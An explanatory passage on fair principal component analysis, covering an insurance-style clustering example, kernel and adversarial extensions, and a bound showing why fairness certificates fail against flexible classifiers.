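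Olfat and Aswani clustered about 6,000 women by physical activity, as an insurer might do to set premiums. After ordinary PCA, the shares of women over 40 in the three clusters were 43%, 33% and 9%. After fair PCA they were 36%, 36% and 37%, so premiums set by cluster would have differed little by age on average. But the fair PCA clusters differed mainly in activity during working hours, while the ordinary PCA clusters differed mainly in activity later in the day. If activity later in the day is a better sign of future medical costs, premiums based on the fair PCA clusters would match those costs less well.

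### Curved patterns and stronger classifiers

PCA can only describe people by weighted sums of their measurements. Nonlinear methods can follow curved patterns, but much less is known about making them fair. The results on extra dimensions require each group's loss to be a linear function of the matrix that describes the projection, which isn't true of a neural network. Excess loss is also hard to measure for a network, because training doesn't guarantee that it finds a group's own best compression. A high excess loss may only mean training went badly. Some popular methods for plotting data, such as t-SNE, don't reconstruct the original data, so they have no reconstruction loss to compare.

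Kernel PCA is a middle option that applies PCA after a fixed nonlinear transformation. Olfat and Aswani extend their methods to it, as do Kleindessner and colleagues, whose version has a running time that grows with the cube of the number of people. A dataset with ten times as many people therefore takes about a thousand times as long.

Researchers also train a neural network to compress data while a second network, the adversary, tries to guess the group from the compressed data. Even if that adversary fails, another may still succeed. Kleindessner and colleagues note that stronger adversaries have recovered the group from supposedly fair data. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out that this is also a problem for auditors and regulators, who would have to certify data without knowing how powerful later users' models will be.

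A bound by Olfat and Aswani shows how hard such a certificate is to give. With high probability, the true Δ is at most

measured Δ + 8 × √(V/n) + a small allowance,

where n is the number of people tested and V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers on five numbers, V is 6, so a test on 10,000 people adds about 0.2 to the measured gap. Once V exceeds 156, the bound adds more than 1 and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that, so the bound is useless against the classifiers most likely to recover the group.
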